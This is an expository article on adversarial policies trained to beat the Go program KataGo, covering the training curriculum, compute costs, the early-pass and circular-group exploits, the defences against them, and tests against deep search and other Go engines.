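where $l$ runs over the points of the board and $p$ over the two players. The target $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ owns the point at the end, 0 if the other player does and 0.5 if they share it, while $\hat{o}$ is the network's prediction and $w_o$ is a constant for each board size. On a full board, each position thus comes with 361 separate facts about how the game ended, in addition to the single fact that the adversary lost. The network can learn which stones tend to survive and which get captured. Most of its layers are shared among all the predictions, so this knowledge is also available to the policy and the value output.

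In the later runs by Tseng and colleagues, the search also gave some weight to the score. A defeat that left the opponent with the whole board was worth about −1.35 instead of −1, which gave a losing player another reason to prefer some moves over others.

None of this guarantees that the adversary will ever win. In an early version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues report using a similar method against an AlphaZero-style chess program. Their attacker learned to beat the version trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not versions trained on 100,000 or more. These versions were weak by the standards of chess programs. They believe the attacker failed because it never found a first win to learn from, and suggest starting it from a network that has already learned to predict the victim's self-play games.

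### The curriculum

To get the adversary its first win, Wang and colleagues started with much weaker victims. KataGo's developers have released networks from its entire training history, so the researchers had a long series of opponents to choose from. They arranged 28 of them in order of difficulty for the original cyclic adversary. All had the same modification to stop them passing too early.

| Steps | Victim | Visits per move | Win rate needed to move on |
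|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Early KataGo networks with 6 blocks | 1 (no search) | 50% |
| 4–6 | Networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks | 1 (no search) | 50% |
| 7–11 | Five networks with 40 blocks, ending with the 2022 network | 1 (no search) | 50% |
| 12–21 | The 2022 network | 2, doubling at each step to 1,024 | 75% |
| 22–28 | The 2022 network | 1,600, then 4,096, doubling to 131,072 | 75% |

The first victim was a network the same size as the adversary's, trained on about 0.2% of the data that the 2022 network eventually used. The pass adversary had a much shorter curriculum of six networks, all without search. The adversary started against the strongest 20-block network and moved on to the next victim when its win rate reached 50%.

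The size of the steps matters because if the next victim is too strong, the adversary stops winning and again has little to learn from. In a later run by Tseng and colleagues, the adversary's win rate fell sharply when the victim's search doubled from 4 visits to 8, and it then made almost no progress, so they added steps at 5, 6 and 7 visits. Later in that run, the curriculum moved from 128 visits to 256 too early, and the adversary learned poorly until the researchers went back to 128.

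Tseng and colleagues usually required the adversary to win 75% of its games before they increased the victim's search, but they raised this to 90% once the victim used about 512 visits or more. An adversary that already wins most of its games learns somewhat less from each one. But games against a victim with half as much search take about half as much computing, so the adversary could still learn more from the same amount of computing by staying with the weaker victim for longer.

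To trace how the attack developed, the expert on Wang's team studied games sampled after about every 10% of the training, which lasted 545 million steps (a step is one use of a recorded position). At first the adversary beat the earliest network in various ways, with no pattern the expert could identify. By about 220 million steps, it was consistently beating the 2022 network without search. It lured the victim into building a large group with few liberties and surrounded that group with ko fights and single stones in atari. From about 270 million steps, it relied mainly on ring-shaped groups.

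Until nearly 500 million training steps, the adversary still did poorly against victims that used search. Its traps were so short that a victim could detect the capture by searching only a few moves ahead. Towards the end of the run, it began to win with traps in which the victim's fatal mistake came several moves before the capture. It seems to have learned these longer traps because the victims in the curriculum searched increasingly deeply.

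The curriculum relies on the victim's earlier networks, which the definition of grey-box access doesn't cover. An attacker who could run only the final version would have no weak early networks to practise on. Varying only the amount of search can still be enough, as it was when Timbers and colleagues attacked their own Go program. But their chess results suggest that an attacker may never start learning if it can't beat the victim even at the lowest search setting.

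### What the training cost

Wang and colleagues trained on several types of graphics chip and converted the totals into V100 GPU-days by measuring how quickly each type generated games. The last column of the table gives each total divided by the number of games.

| Program | V100 GPU-days | Training games | V100 time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary | 20.4 | 92,000 | 19 seconds |
| Original cyclic adversary | 2,223 | 1.01 million | 190 seconds |
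| The 2022 network | at least 15,881 | 56.6 million | 24 seconds |

Training the pass adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Training the original cyclic adversary took 14%, although it played less than 2% as many games as KataGo. Its games used so much compute because the compute per game rises roughly in proportion to the victim's search, and by the last step of the curriculum the victim was using 131,072 visits per move. KataGo used at most 1,500 visits per move in the public training run that produced the 2022 network.

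Most of the compute therefore went into training against the later victims. Tseng and colleagues report that the adversary first beat the 2022 network with its search turned off after 227 million training steps and 164 GPU-days, which was 42% of the total steps but only 7% of the total compute. The remaining 2,059 GPU-days went into beating the same network with search turned on.

The adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's depends on how much compute KataGo is estimated to have used. Wang and colleagues scaled up their estimate from the last private run, including its early weeks, when the networks were small and needed less compute, so they treat their total as a minimum.

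Tseng and colleagues left those weeks out. In its last 118.5 days, the private run used larger networks and spent 5,451 GPU-days on generating 760.8 million positions. The public run also searched more deeply, and they allowed for this by adding 25% to the cost of each position. With the numbers of positions in millions, their estimate for the 2022 network is

$$6{,}730 + (2{,}898.8 - 1{,}229.4) \times \frac{5{,}451}{760.8} \times 1.25 \approx 21{,}681 \text{ GPU-days}$$

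The first number covers the whole private run, and the bracket covers the positions that the public run added. The later paper puts the adversary's share at 10% because it uses this higher total.

The second estimate is probably closer because it compares networks of similar size, but it is still rough. KataGo stores network results and reuses them when a search returns to the same position, which typically saves 20% to 50% of the work. Wang and colleagues warn that if the public run reused many more results than the private one, even their minimum estimate could be too high.

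A working attack also required less than the full 2,223 GPU-days. An earlier checkpoint of the cyclic adversary, trained for 1,206 GPU-days, won 94% of its games against the modified 2022 network at 4,096 visits, compared with 95.7% for the final version. Training that checkpoint took 7.6% as much compute as training KataGo by the first estimate and 5.6% by the second.

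## The first exploit found: inducing an early pass

In November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* that their first adversary, the pass adversary, won more than 99% of its games against KataGo's 2022 network playing without search. The adversary plays Go badly and wins by getting KataGo to pass when KataGo is behind under the computer scoring rules.

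### How the attack works

The adversary walls off one corner and keeps it free of KataGo's stones. KataGo takes the rest of the board, where the adversary scatters weak stones. An experienced player would consider those stones dead and the game over. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

The corner's empty points touch only the adversary's stones, so they count for the adversary under area scoring. KataGo's much larger region has the adversary's stones scattered through it, so much of the empty space there counts for neither player. KataGo's version of the rules would remove those stones if they lay in pass-alive territory, but this territory is not pass-alive, because the adversary could eventually surround and capture KataGo's enclosing stones if KataGo passed forever.

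The two ways of counting can produce different winners. Suppose the adversary, as Black, has 50 stones around a corner with 40 empty points, and 25 stones scattered elsewhere. KataGo has 75 stones, and the remaining 171 points are empty and touch stones of both colours. Human players would remove the 25 dead stones and give KataGo the whole area outside the corner, so it would win by 277.5 points to 90, including komi. Under the computer rules, the dead stones stay and the 171 empty points count for nobody, so the adversary wins by 115 to 81.5.

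*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project page of FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, notes that KataGo could easily capture most of the scattered stones and win decisively. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, pointed out in a Reddit thread started by xutw21 that a single white stone in Black's corner, even a dead one, would also have cancelled the territory there and given White the game by komi.

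### The results and what they reveal about KataGo's judgement

The best version of the pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's 2022 network without search. Wang and colleagues examined another 250 games in detail. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass.

After its final move in each game, KataGo's value output put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won 1.2% of the games. On average, it predicted a 134.5-point win one move before an 86-point loss. The adversary's far smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%. That network's typical error in predicting the score was under 2 points, compared with more than 220 for KataGo (the square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper). A network can therefore learn to judge these positions correctly. Wang and colleagues suspect that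 KataGo misjudged them because they differ so much from the positions in its self-play games.

To test whether any nonsensical play would have the same effect, the researchers wrote four simple scripts. One plays random legal moves, and another plays random moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has space. A third fills that ring in order, and the fourth copies the opponent's moves across a diagonal. If KataGo passes and passing in reply would win the game, all four scripts pass.

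The edge script did best, winning 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network without search. The scripts usually won only because of komi, so they almost never won as Black, and none worked well once KataGo used four visits. The pass adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points. An older 20-block KataGo network, the first opponent in the pass adversary's curriculum, lost every game to the edge and random scripts when playing without search. Early passes were evidently easy to provoke, but the trained adversary was much better at exploiting them.

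The adversary also came to specialise in beating its final opponent. For much of training it beat both the 2022 network and the older 20-block network in more than 90% of games. By the end, its win rate against the older network had fallen to about 22%, even though that network is weaker at Go.

### A little search stops it

The attack depends on KataGo not looking two moves ahead. If the search tries a pass and then a pass by the opponent, it reaches the end of the game, where the software uses the actual result instead of the network's mistaken estimate. A very short search may never try the second pass, because it tries only replies to which KataGo's policy output gives a high probability.

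The pass adversary, using the recursive search that simulates KataGo's own, won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 visits and 8% when KataGo used 16. At 32 KataGo visits, the adversary could no longer exploit it. Giving the adversary more visits with the simpler, non-recursive search did not help, even when KataGo used only 8.

Wang and colleagues reported far stronger results in their 2022 draft than in the published paper. Their abstract for a workshop on machine learning safety gives a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman", and their abstract for a workshop on reinforcement learning gives one above 80%. An abstract quoted on a Go forum at the time specifies 64 visits for the 80% figure.

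David Wu, KataGo's creator, had trouble reproducing the early results. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, Wu found that the network passed wrongly without search, but even a tiny amount of search prevented this. He reportedly thought the difference might come from a bug in KataGo's self-play code, which the researchers used for most of their tests. In the published results, the attack works against slightly more search than Wu found, but much less than the researchers claimed in their draft.

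Wu also objected to the label "near-superhuman". He argued in the Reddit thread that 64 visits might be enough for that level in positions like those from self-play, but that there was no reason to expect the same strength in positions this strange. He wrote that even in professional games, KataGo with tens of thousands of playouts fairly often misses a major tactic that the human players see. He still thought the research was good and interesting.

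### Did KataGo really lose?

Many Go players thought the researchers had beaten a scoring system. One player wrote on the Online Go Server forum, in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), that "they just beat the server, or the ruleset". All of that server's rulesets include a stage for removing dead stones, so the trick should not work there. In the Reddit thread, a player who gave their rank as 6-dan, a strong amateur level, called the research worthless and an insult to the Go community.

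A former moderator of the server recalled that a cheat had used a similar trick a couple of years earlier, winning games from several accounts by provoking a bot into passing too early. The moderator shut down the affected bots, and they returned a few days later with a fairly easy fix.

Some critics went further and argued that the researchers had scored the games under rules KataGo had not trained on. They cited Wu's paper, which says that self-play did not require players to capture stones inside pass-alive territory. But KataGo's territory in these games was not pass-alive, so this exception did not apply. Tony Wang, one of the researchers, replied on LessWrong that KataGo would have lost the published example games under every version of area scoring it had ever supported.

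The critics also suspected that KataGo was passing as a courtesy, as a human would when a game seems nearly over. KataGo's friendlyPassOk option encourages this, but Wang and colleagues had switched off that and similar options. They had also included the rules in the network's input, as KataGo is designed to allow. Wu estimated that games under these exact rules made up a few per cent of KataGo's training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting close variants that differ only in details such as ko.

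Several critics changed their minds, including Kellin Pelrine, who first argued on Reddit that the attack exploited the documentation and interpretation of the rules more than the program. After Gleave explained the definition of pass-alive territory, Pelrine agreed that this was not the whole explanation, and he later joined the team as its Go expert.

A better objection does not depend on disputing that KataGo lost under the rules it was given. One LessWrong commenter argued that the network is only meant to suggest moves for the search to check. With a reasonable amount of search, KataGo plays on instead of passing. Training the network to recognise such positions would use up capacity that it needs for ordinary Go, or make KataGo slower to pass and more annoying to play against. The commenter argued that a mistake made with little search in such an unusual position does not show that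 the network should be trained for it. Another commenter said that KataGo was behaving as its human users would want.

The researchers are right about the rules. The best evidence is that KataGo stops passing once it searches a little, under the same rules and scoring. If passing had been correct under those rules, more search would not have changed its move, so its estimate of a near-certain win was wrong.

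The critics are right that the exploit matters little to people who use KataGo. Users normally give it far more than 32 visits, and under human rules it would have won these games. One of the researchers tried to copy the adversary's style by hand, with limited success. The paper shows one win, by 18.5 points, against a KataGo bot on the KGS server. That bot had friendlyPassOk switched on, so it may well have passed because of that setting.

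Gleave asked the Reddit critics why KataGo's self-play training had not found and removed such a simple mistake. Commenters offered two plausible explanations. In self-play the losing side tends to keep playing, so most dead stones are gone by the time the game ends and the network rarely sees a board like the adversary's. KataGo also searches during training, so it can reject a bad pass without its policy output having to learn why the pass is bad. Training on other rules may also have contributed. Under territory scoring, KataGo's rules continue the game with two clean-up phases after the players pass, so passing with dead stones on the board does not immediately decide the result. The network may not have fully learned to distinguish these rules from the ones used in the attack. Nobody in these discussions tested any of the three explanations.

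### Forbidding the pass

Wang and colleagues next changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while the outcome might still change. Their pass-alive defence works after the search has finished and applies two rules:

- KataGo may pass only if it has no legal moves, or if its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory.
- KataGo may not play inside its own pass-alive territory.

Without the second rule, a program that the first rule stops from passing might fill in its own eyes and eventually lose stones that no opponent could otherwise have captured. The defence identifies pass-alive areas with a function already in KataGo, based on an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976.

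The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the defended network in one test and all 1,600 in another. These results also confirmed that KataGo had been losing because it passed early, since the adversary had no other way to win.

The defence made KataGo slightly weaker. Against the ordinary 2022 network, the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 when both sides used 2,048 visits. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce and corresponds to about 30 Elo points, though Wang and colleagues call the two versions roughly equal.

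One known flaw in the defence is that it can stop a player from passing in a seki, where a player needs that option. In the seki position described earlier, the defended program has to play on, which turns a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5. The adversary that learned to set up seki exploited this flaw. An attack on the defended network could therefore succeed only because of the defence, so the researchers also had to test any new adversary on the unmodified KataGo.

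The defence also makes KataGo play on long after a game is clearly won or lost, which frustrates human opponents. It relies on hand-written knowledge of Go, so it offers little help to designers of other systems.

### Would search have been enough?

Search looked like a simpler repair. One Reddit commenter suggested giving KataGo at least 100 visits a move, which took half a second on the commenter's inexpensive graphics card. Gleave agreed that search looked promising but did not know whether it removed the weakness or only made it harder to find. He compared the second possibility to gradient masking, in which a defence hides the information that attackers use to construct misleading images but leaves the image classifier just as easy to fool. He guessed that KataGo would need closer to 1,600 visits.

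Wu doubted that any general solution could work without something like search. He argued that people also misjudge unfamiliar situations at first glance and do better when they have time to think. Gleave worried that a search can rarely reach the end of a game, so it usually has to rely on the network's estimates of unfinished positions. If those estimates are badly wrong, searching deeper may reduce the damage without preventing it.

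The pass attack could not settle this disagreement, because search could stop it unusually easily. The fatal mistake was only two passes from the end of the game, where the rules determine the result exactly. A harder test would need a mistake whose consequences appear many moves later, in positions the network also misjudges. Wu raised the related question of whether retraining KataGo on positions like these would make it broadly resistant, or whether a slightly different adversary would beat it again.

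By the end of November 2022, the researchers had a new attack that did not depend on passing. This attack, the original cyclic adversary, was trained against the defended network. It wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, so KataGo loses under human rules too.

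## How the circular-group attack wins a game

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a 6-dan amateur, annotated one of the cyclic adversary's wins as a typical example. Wang and colleagues' paper includes his commentary, and the *Game analysis* page of the project's website has the full game record. KataGo's 2022 network played Black, with the defence against early passing switched on, and used 1,600 visits of search per move. The adversary played White with 600 visits, after 498 million of its eventual 545 million training steps. White won by 83.5 points in 298 moves.

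### The annotated game

White's opening moves were poor. By move 9, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90%, and Pelrine writes that a human in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage in that position.

At move 20, White began building a small group in one quarter of the board, a manoeuvre that recurs throughout the adversary's games. The group had a compact "square four" shape with no room for two eyes, so by normal standards it was dead. White played most of its other moves on the second and third lines from the edge, which let KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this prepares the later attack, because KataGo often leaves moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong.

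From move 74, White used the apparently dead stones to help set up an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it led KataGo into forming a ring in the top left, a group that looped round and joined itself but had no link to KataGo's other stones. The ring enclosed a small white group, and White gradually surrounded the ring from outside.

KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189 by playing a single stone at a point Pelrine marks, and would then still have won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere, and after that the ring could not escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, but Black could not make up the loss.

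Pelrine considers the saving moves trivial for any human of KataGo's usual strength. He thinks that someone who had played for only a few months, or even less, might have found them. Such a player would not need to calculate far ahead, because beginners soon learn to ask whether a large group has two eyes or a way out, and White was visibly closing the ways out. Black was so far ahead that it could easily have used a move to protect the group and kept its lead.

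### Why the ring dies

A ring has liberties around its outer edge and between it and the enemy stones inside. Black's ring often looks safe because capturing those stones would give it a large empty area in which to make two eyes. White has to capture the ring first, so the two sides race to fill each other's liberties.

An invented position shows how the race can turn. Black's ring has eight outside liberties, and White's group inside it has a one-point eye. The two groups also share three liberties, so the ring has 11 in total and the inner group has four. Black needs four moves to capture the inner group, filling the three shared liberties first and the eye last. White begins to fill the ring's outside liberties, one per turn.

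| Outside liberties left when Black decides to respond | Result |
|---|---|
| 7, 6 or 5 | Black captures the inner group with moves to spare |
| 4 | Black captures the inner group just in time |
| 3 | White captures the ring |

Black can safely play elsewhere three times, but a fourth time loses the ring. In the last row, Black fills the three shared points while White fills the three outside ones, and White's third move captures the ring. Black began that exchange with six liberties to White's four, but lost because each shared point it filled was also one of its own liberties, and White did not need to fill any of them.

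If the inner group has two eyes, Black cannot win the race, so the ring has to make two eyes of its own, connect to a living group or capture part of the white wall around it. In real games, ko fights and threats elsewhere on the board complicate the count, but a large group can still be dead already even when it has plenty of liberties.

Some rings survive with eyes that would normally be false. David Wu gives the example of the two-headed dragon in a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*. An eye is false when the stones around it connect to each other only through the eye itself, so the opponent can threaten one part and force the player to fill the eye to save it. In a ring, the stones on either side of the eye also connect around the rest of the group, so the threat fails and two such eyes can be enough for the group to live. A player therefore has to work out whether each ring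 can survive.

### KataGo's confidence

According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a game it loses to the adversary. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. FAR AI notes that by then KataGo's position may have been irreversibly lost for many moves.

The researchers measured the error with a standard penalty called binary cross-entropy. If KataGo gives itself a probability $p$ of winning, the penalty is

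$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if KataGo wins} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if KataGo loses} \end{cases}$$

A 50% estimate that KataGo will win carries a penalty of 0.69 whatever the result. For a 99% estimate, the penalty is only 0.01 if KataGo wins but 4.6 if it loses, so confident mistakes score much worse. In games that the adversary won against the 2022 network with 4,096 visits, the average penalty stayed high for most of the game and came close to the level of KataGo's self-play games only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

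Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth before it settles. In one randomly chosen game, also at 4,096 visits, the adversary captured the ring at move 273 and went on to win by 140.5 points. The *Game analysis* page lists KataGo's estimates of its own chances shortly before the capture:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
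| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

A ko fight was under way, which can change who is ahead from one move to the next. But the adversary's estimates moved much more slowly and were less extreme, so the position probably did not justify all of the swings in KataGo's.

The overconfidence also makes the mistake harder to correct. KataGo's search favours moves that lead to high values, but when nearly every move appears to win, the values barely differ. A move that saves the ring then looks hardly better than one that gains a point or two elsewhere. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), an essay by a Go player, describes behaviour that fits this explanation. Under the attack, KataGo plays elsewhere instead of defending its ring, often choosing the small, slack moves that Go programs make when they are far ahead.

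### The win rates

The finished adversary, using 600 visits a move, played more than 1,000 games against each of the two defended settings and exactly 1,000 against each of the undefended ones:

| Victim | Victim's search | Games the adversary won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, defended | none | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| 2022 network, undefended | none | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| 2022 network, defended | 4,096 visits | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
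| 2022 network, undefended | 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |

The cyclic adversary did at least as well without the defence, so it does not depend on the seki flaw that the defence introduced. Wang and colleagues also checked that none of its wins came from getting KataGo to pass early. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used far more than 4,096 visits of search.

Odd play alone does not produce these results. Simple scripts had sometimes beaten KataGo by filling the edge or playing at random, but they had little success against the defended network, even when it used no search. Only the script that copied its opponent's moves won any games, and it did so very occasionally.

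The adversary wins and loses by large margins. The *Cyclic attack* page of the project's website shows ten sample games against the defended network at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to draw KataGo into building a big ring, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

More search did not improve the adversary. Against the defended network playing with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and using more than 600 may have hurt it. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that its strategy gains little from looking further ahead.

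The attack also needs space. Against KataGo with 8,192 visits of search, the cyclic adversary built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12×12. The pass adversary, by contrast, could win on every size down to 7×7 when KataGo played without search. A smaller board probably has too little room for an inner group, a ring and an outer wall. Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the limit, because 9×9 and 12×12 boards each made up 4% of the cyclic adversary's training games.

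### How the strategy emerged

In the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers recalls that the team considered cancelling the training run that produced this adversary. They doubted whether their method could beat KataGo once the pass attack no longer worked, but let the run continue because they had idle chips. A few days later, the adversary's win rate suddenly jumped.

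To study how the attack developed, Pelrine examined five games against each of four victims at every stage. The victims were an early 6-block network, a 20-block network, and the 2022 network with and without search, all with the defence switched on. In every game that the adversary won, the victim had misjudged a crucial capture. Pelrine found no game that a victim lost merely by playing too cautiously.

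In its first wins, against the 6-block network, the adversary usually captured stones very soon after the victim's mistake. This suggests that KataGo's early networks misjudge liberties in many kinds of position when they play without search.

At about 220 million training steps, the adversary was surrounding large groups with ko fights and stones in atari. The victim's decisive mistake was often to fill one of a group's last two liberties to keep two parts of it connected. In one example, KataGo could have secured its main group by giving up a few stones at the bottom of the board. Instead it tried to keep everything, and White captured the whole right side. Some of the groups the adversary attacked at this stage were rings, but most were not.

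As this method became more effective against the stronger networks, it became less effective against the 6-block one. Pelrine doubts that the weaker network understood these positions any better. It made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, including captures of the many stones that the adversary had left in atari, and some of those captures happened to rescue the large group. A stronger network would usually ignore the stones and take more valuable points elsewhere, which is normally the better choice.

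The adversary switched to the circular-group attack at about 270 million training steps, but it still lost to KataGo when KataGo used search. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary won more than 95% of games against KataGo without search after about 200 million steps, and needed roughly another 300 million to beat KataGo reliably at 4,096 visits.

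Pelrine measured the length of the adversary's traps by counting the moves from the victim's last chance to win the game to the earliest possible capture of the ring. Successful attacks on the network with 4,096 visits seemed to need a count of at least three. Many earlier traps had lower counts, often because the adversary still left stones in atari and started ko fights. In 25 wins by the 498-million-step version against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the count averaged 6.4 moves, although in six of the games it was only three.

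Against the network with a deep search of 4,096 visits, the adversary's average losing margin shrank gradually before its win rate rose sharply.

### How the adversary loses

In all ten of its losses that Pelrine examined, the adversary still induced KataGo to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring, partly because its search did not account for KataGo's search. In the other six, it never had a clear chance, and KataGo broke the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group.

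KataGo may have saved some of these rings by accident, as the 6-block network apparently did. Pelrine notes that most of the moves that saved them were also ordinary ways to finish a game with a large lead. The escapes therefore do not show that KataGo had detected the danger.

An experienced Go player in the LessWrong discussion observed that the adversary often blunders several times after reaching a winning position, which lets KataGo recover before the adversary regains the advantage. People who use the same trick almost always prevent a comeback once they are ahead. The commenter's explanation is that the adversary trained against a victim that rarely punished these mistakes, so it never learned to avoid them.

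An opponent who sees the danger can easily beat the cyclic adversary. Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors and a novice at Go, won both his games against the finished version, by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, according to the *Human games* page of the project's website. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games, so the cyclic adversary seems to have learned a little more ordinary Go.

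The team also ran the cyclic adversary as a bot on the public server KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games, which are much stronger evidence of its level than two games by a member of the team, and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. That is still novice level, since amateur kyu ranks count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1, with the dan ranks above them.

In all these games against humans, the adversary's search predicted its opponents' moves as if they were the 2022 network playing without search. A better model of human play might have helped, but Wang and colleagues doubt that the adversary would have won many more games, because it also does badly against some other KataGo networks. They did not test this. The wrong model alone is a weak explanation for losing to a novice, because KataGo's search also predicts human opponents as if they were copies of itself, and KataGo still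 beats professionals.

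## Testing the attack against deeper search, other programs and by human hand

The cyclic attack tested search harder than the pass attack could, because a doomed ring of stones can stay on the board for dozens of moves. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo up to ten million visits a move, then tested the same adversary against two programs it had not been trained against. Kellin Pelrine also tried to carry out the attack himself.

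### KataGo at ten million visits

The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout. Against the undefended 2022 network, it won 41 of 50 games (82%) when KataGo used a million visits and 36 of 50 (72%) when KataGo used ten million. With so few games, the true win rates could be from about 69% to 91% and from 58% to 84%, respectively. The drop between these two settings may be due to chance, but the drop from 97.3% at 4,096 visits is too large to be chance.

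A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. By comparison, ELF OpenGo used 80,000 in its games against professionals. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran KataGo's search on 10 parallel threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million, instead of the usual one. Parallel threads tend to weaken a search slightly for the same number of visits, so KataGo was probably a little weaker than it would have been on one thread.

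The extra search gained KataGo surprisingly little, as some Elo arithmetic shows. A player who wins a share $w$ of games performs as if rated

$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{w}{1-w}$$

points above the opponent. The adversary's 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 points and its 72% to a lead of about 160. KataGo thus gained some 460 points by searching 2,400 times as many positions. In ordinary games it should have gained far more. Wang and colleagues estimate that a 50-fold increase in search is worth 834 points to an older KataGo network, and 2,400 is almost 50 × 50. On that trend the gain would be around 1,660 points, although the trend may well flatten at such depths.

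### What deeper search finds and misses

The adversary's falling win rate doesn't prove that search helps KataGo judge rings correctly. Wang and colleagues list three other possible causes. First, the adversary predicts KataGo's moves without simulating its search, so the predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. An older version of the adversary won all its test games when it did simulate the full search. Second, KataGo plays less like the adversary's training opponents when it searches very deeply. Third, KataGo may build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms, who is less likely to eat a poisonous one but no better at recognising it.

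To avoid these problems, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. He chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear-cut. The researchers then searched each position again with more visits and noted which move KataGo ranked first. The ring was already on the board and the adversary was not playing, so neither the adversary's predictions nor KataGo's bias towards rings could affect the result. They also tested six positions in which KataGo's last chance came only three moves before the ring could be captured.

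| KataGo's visits | Ten positions: winning move | Ten positions: inconclusive move | Ten positions: losing move | Six short traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

An inconclusive move only postpones the decision, usually by making a threat that the opponent has to answer. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. It solved five of the six short traps with that many visits. It missed the remaining one with a million visits but solved it with 2.5 million.

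Search therefore helps KataGo detect the danger. But the sample is small, and these traps were relatively easy because they came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits.

The finished adversary had trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits, and it set longer traps than the older version. The researchers sampled 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to escape and the earliest possible capture. The average was 8.36 moves, compared with 6.36 in 25 of the older version's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits. A t-test gives p = 0.014, so a difference this large would arise in about one in 70 comparisons if the true averages were equal. None of the traps at ten million visits was shorter than five moves.

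Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary had partly adapted to deeper search by setting up more complex positions. Some of the difference could instead come from counting only games the adversary won, which leaves out those where KataGo escaped the more obvious traps. The researchers think this effect is small because the adversary won 76.7% of the games. It may be larger than they think, because six of the older version's 25 traps were only three moves long, and leaving those out raises its average to about 7.4 moves, which closes half the gap.

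In the most demanding test, the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the saving move. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is around 100 times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other, and one move would take more than four days on the consumer hardware mentioned above. Since KataGo had already failed in these positions with a million visits, the test doesn't show how often it would lose whole games with a billion.

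David Wu, KataGo's creator, explained in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* how such a deep search can still miss the right move. The policy guides the search, so KataGo may be slow to try a saving move that the policy rates as unlikely. Once it does, a few visits are enough if the network evaluates the resulting position as good. If not, the search must also find the next good move, which may have a low probability too. Wu said that when this happens several times in a row, ten million visits might not be enough.

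An invented example shows how quickly the cost grows. Suppose nearly all moves look equally good, so that the visits follow the policy's probabilities. KataGo must find $k$ unlikely moves in a row before the network sees what is at stake, and the policy gives each a probability $p$. Ignoring the opponent's alternatives, the search first reaches the end of the sequence after about

$$N \approx \frac{1}{p^k}$$

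visits. If $p$ is 1%, a sequence of three such moves takes a million visits, four take 100 million and five take ten billion. An adversary that makes its trap one such move longer forces KataGo to search 100 times as much.

People use general rules to avoid working through long sequences of moves. A commenter on Gleave and colleagues' LessWrong post gave the example of a race between a group with 23 liberties and one with 22. A human player counts them and concludes that the group with more liberties will win. The commenter suspected that Go programs haven't really learned such rules, although they appear to have most of the time.

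With unlimited search, any program would play perfectly. Wang and colleagues recommend search as a practical way to make programs more robust, but they doubt that search alone can solve the problem without revolutionary progress in hardware.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without retraining it, against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, an open-source program that volunteers trained by a method similar to AlphaGo Zero's. Both programs used their final networks, ELF with 80,000 playouts a move and Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits. At these settings, each won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network with 128 visits. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, because modelling the other two programs would have taken a lot of extra software work.

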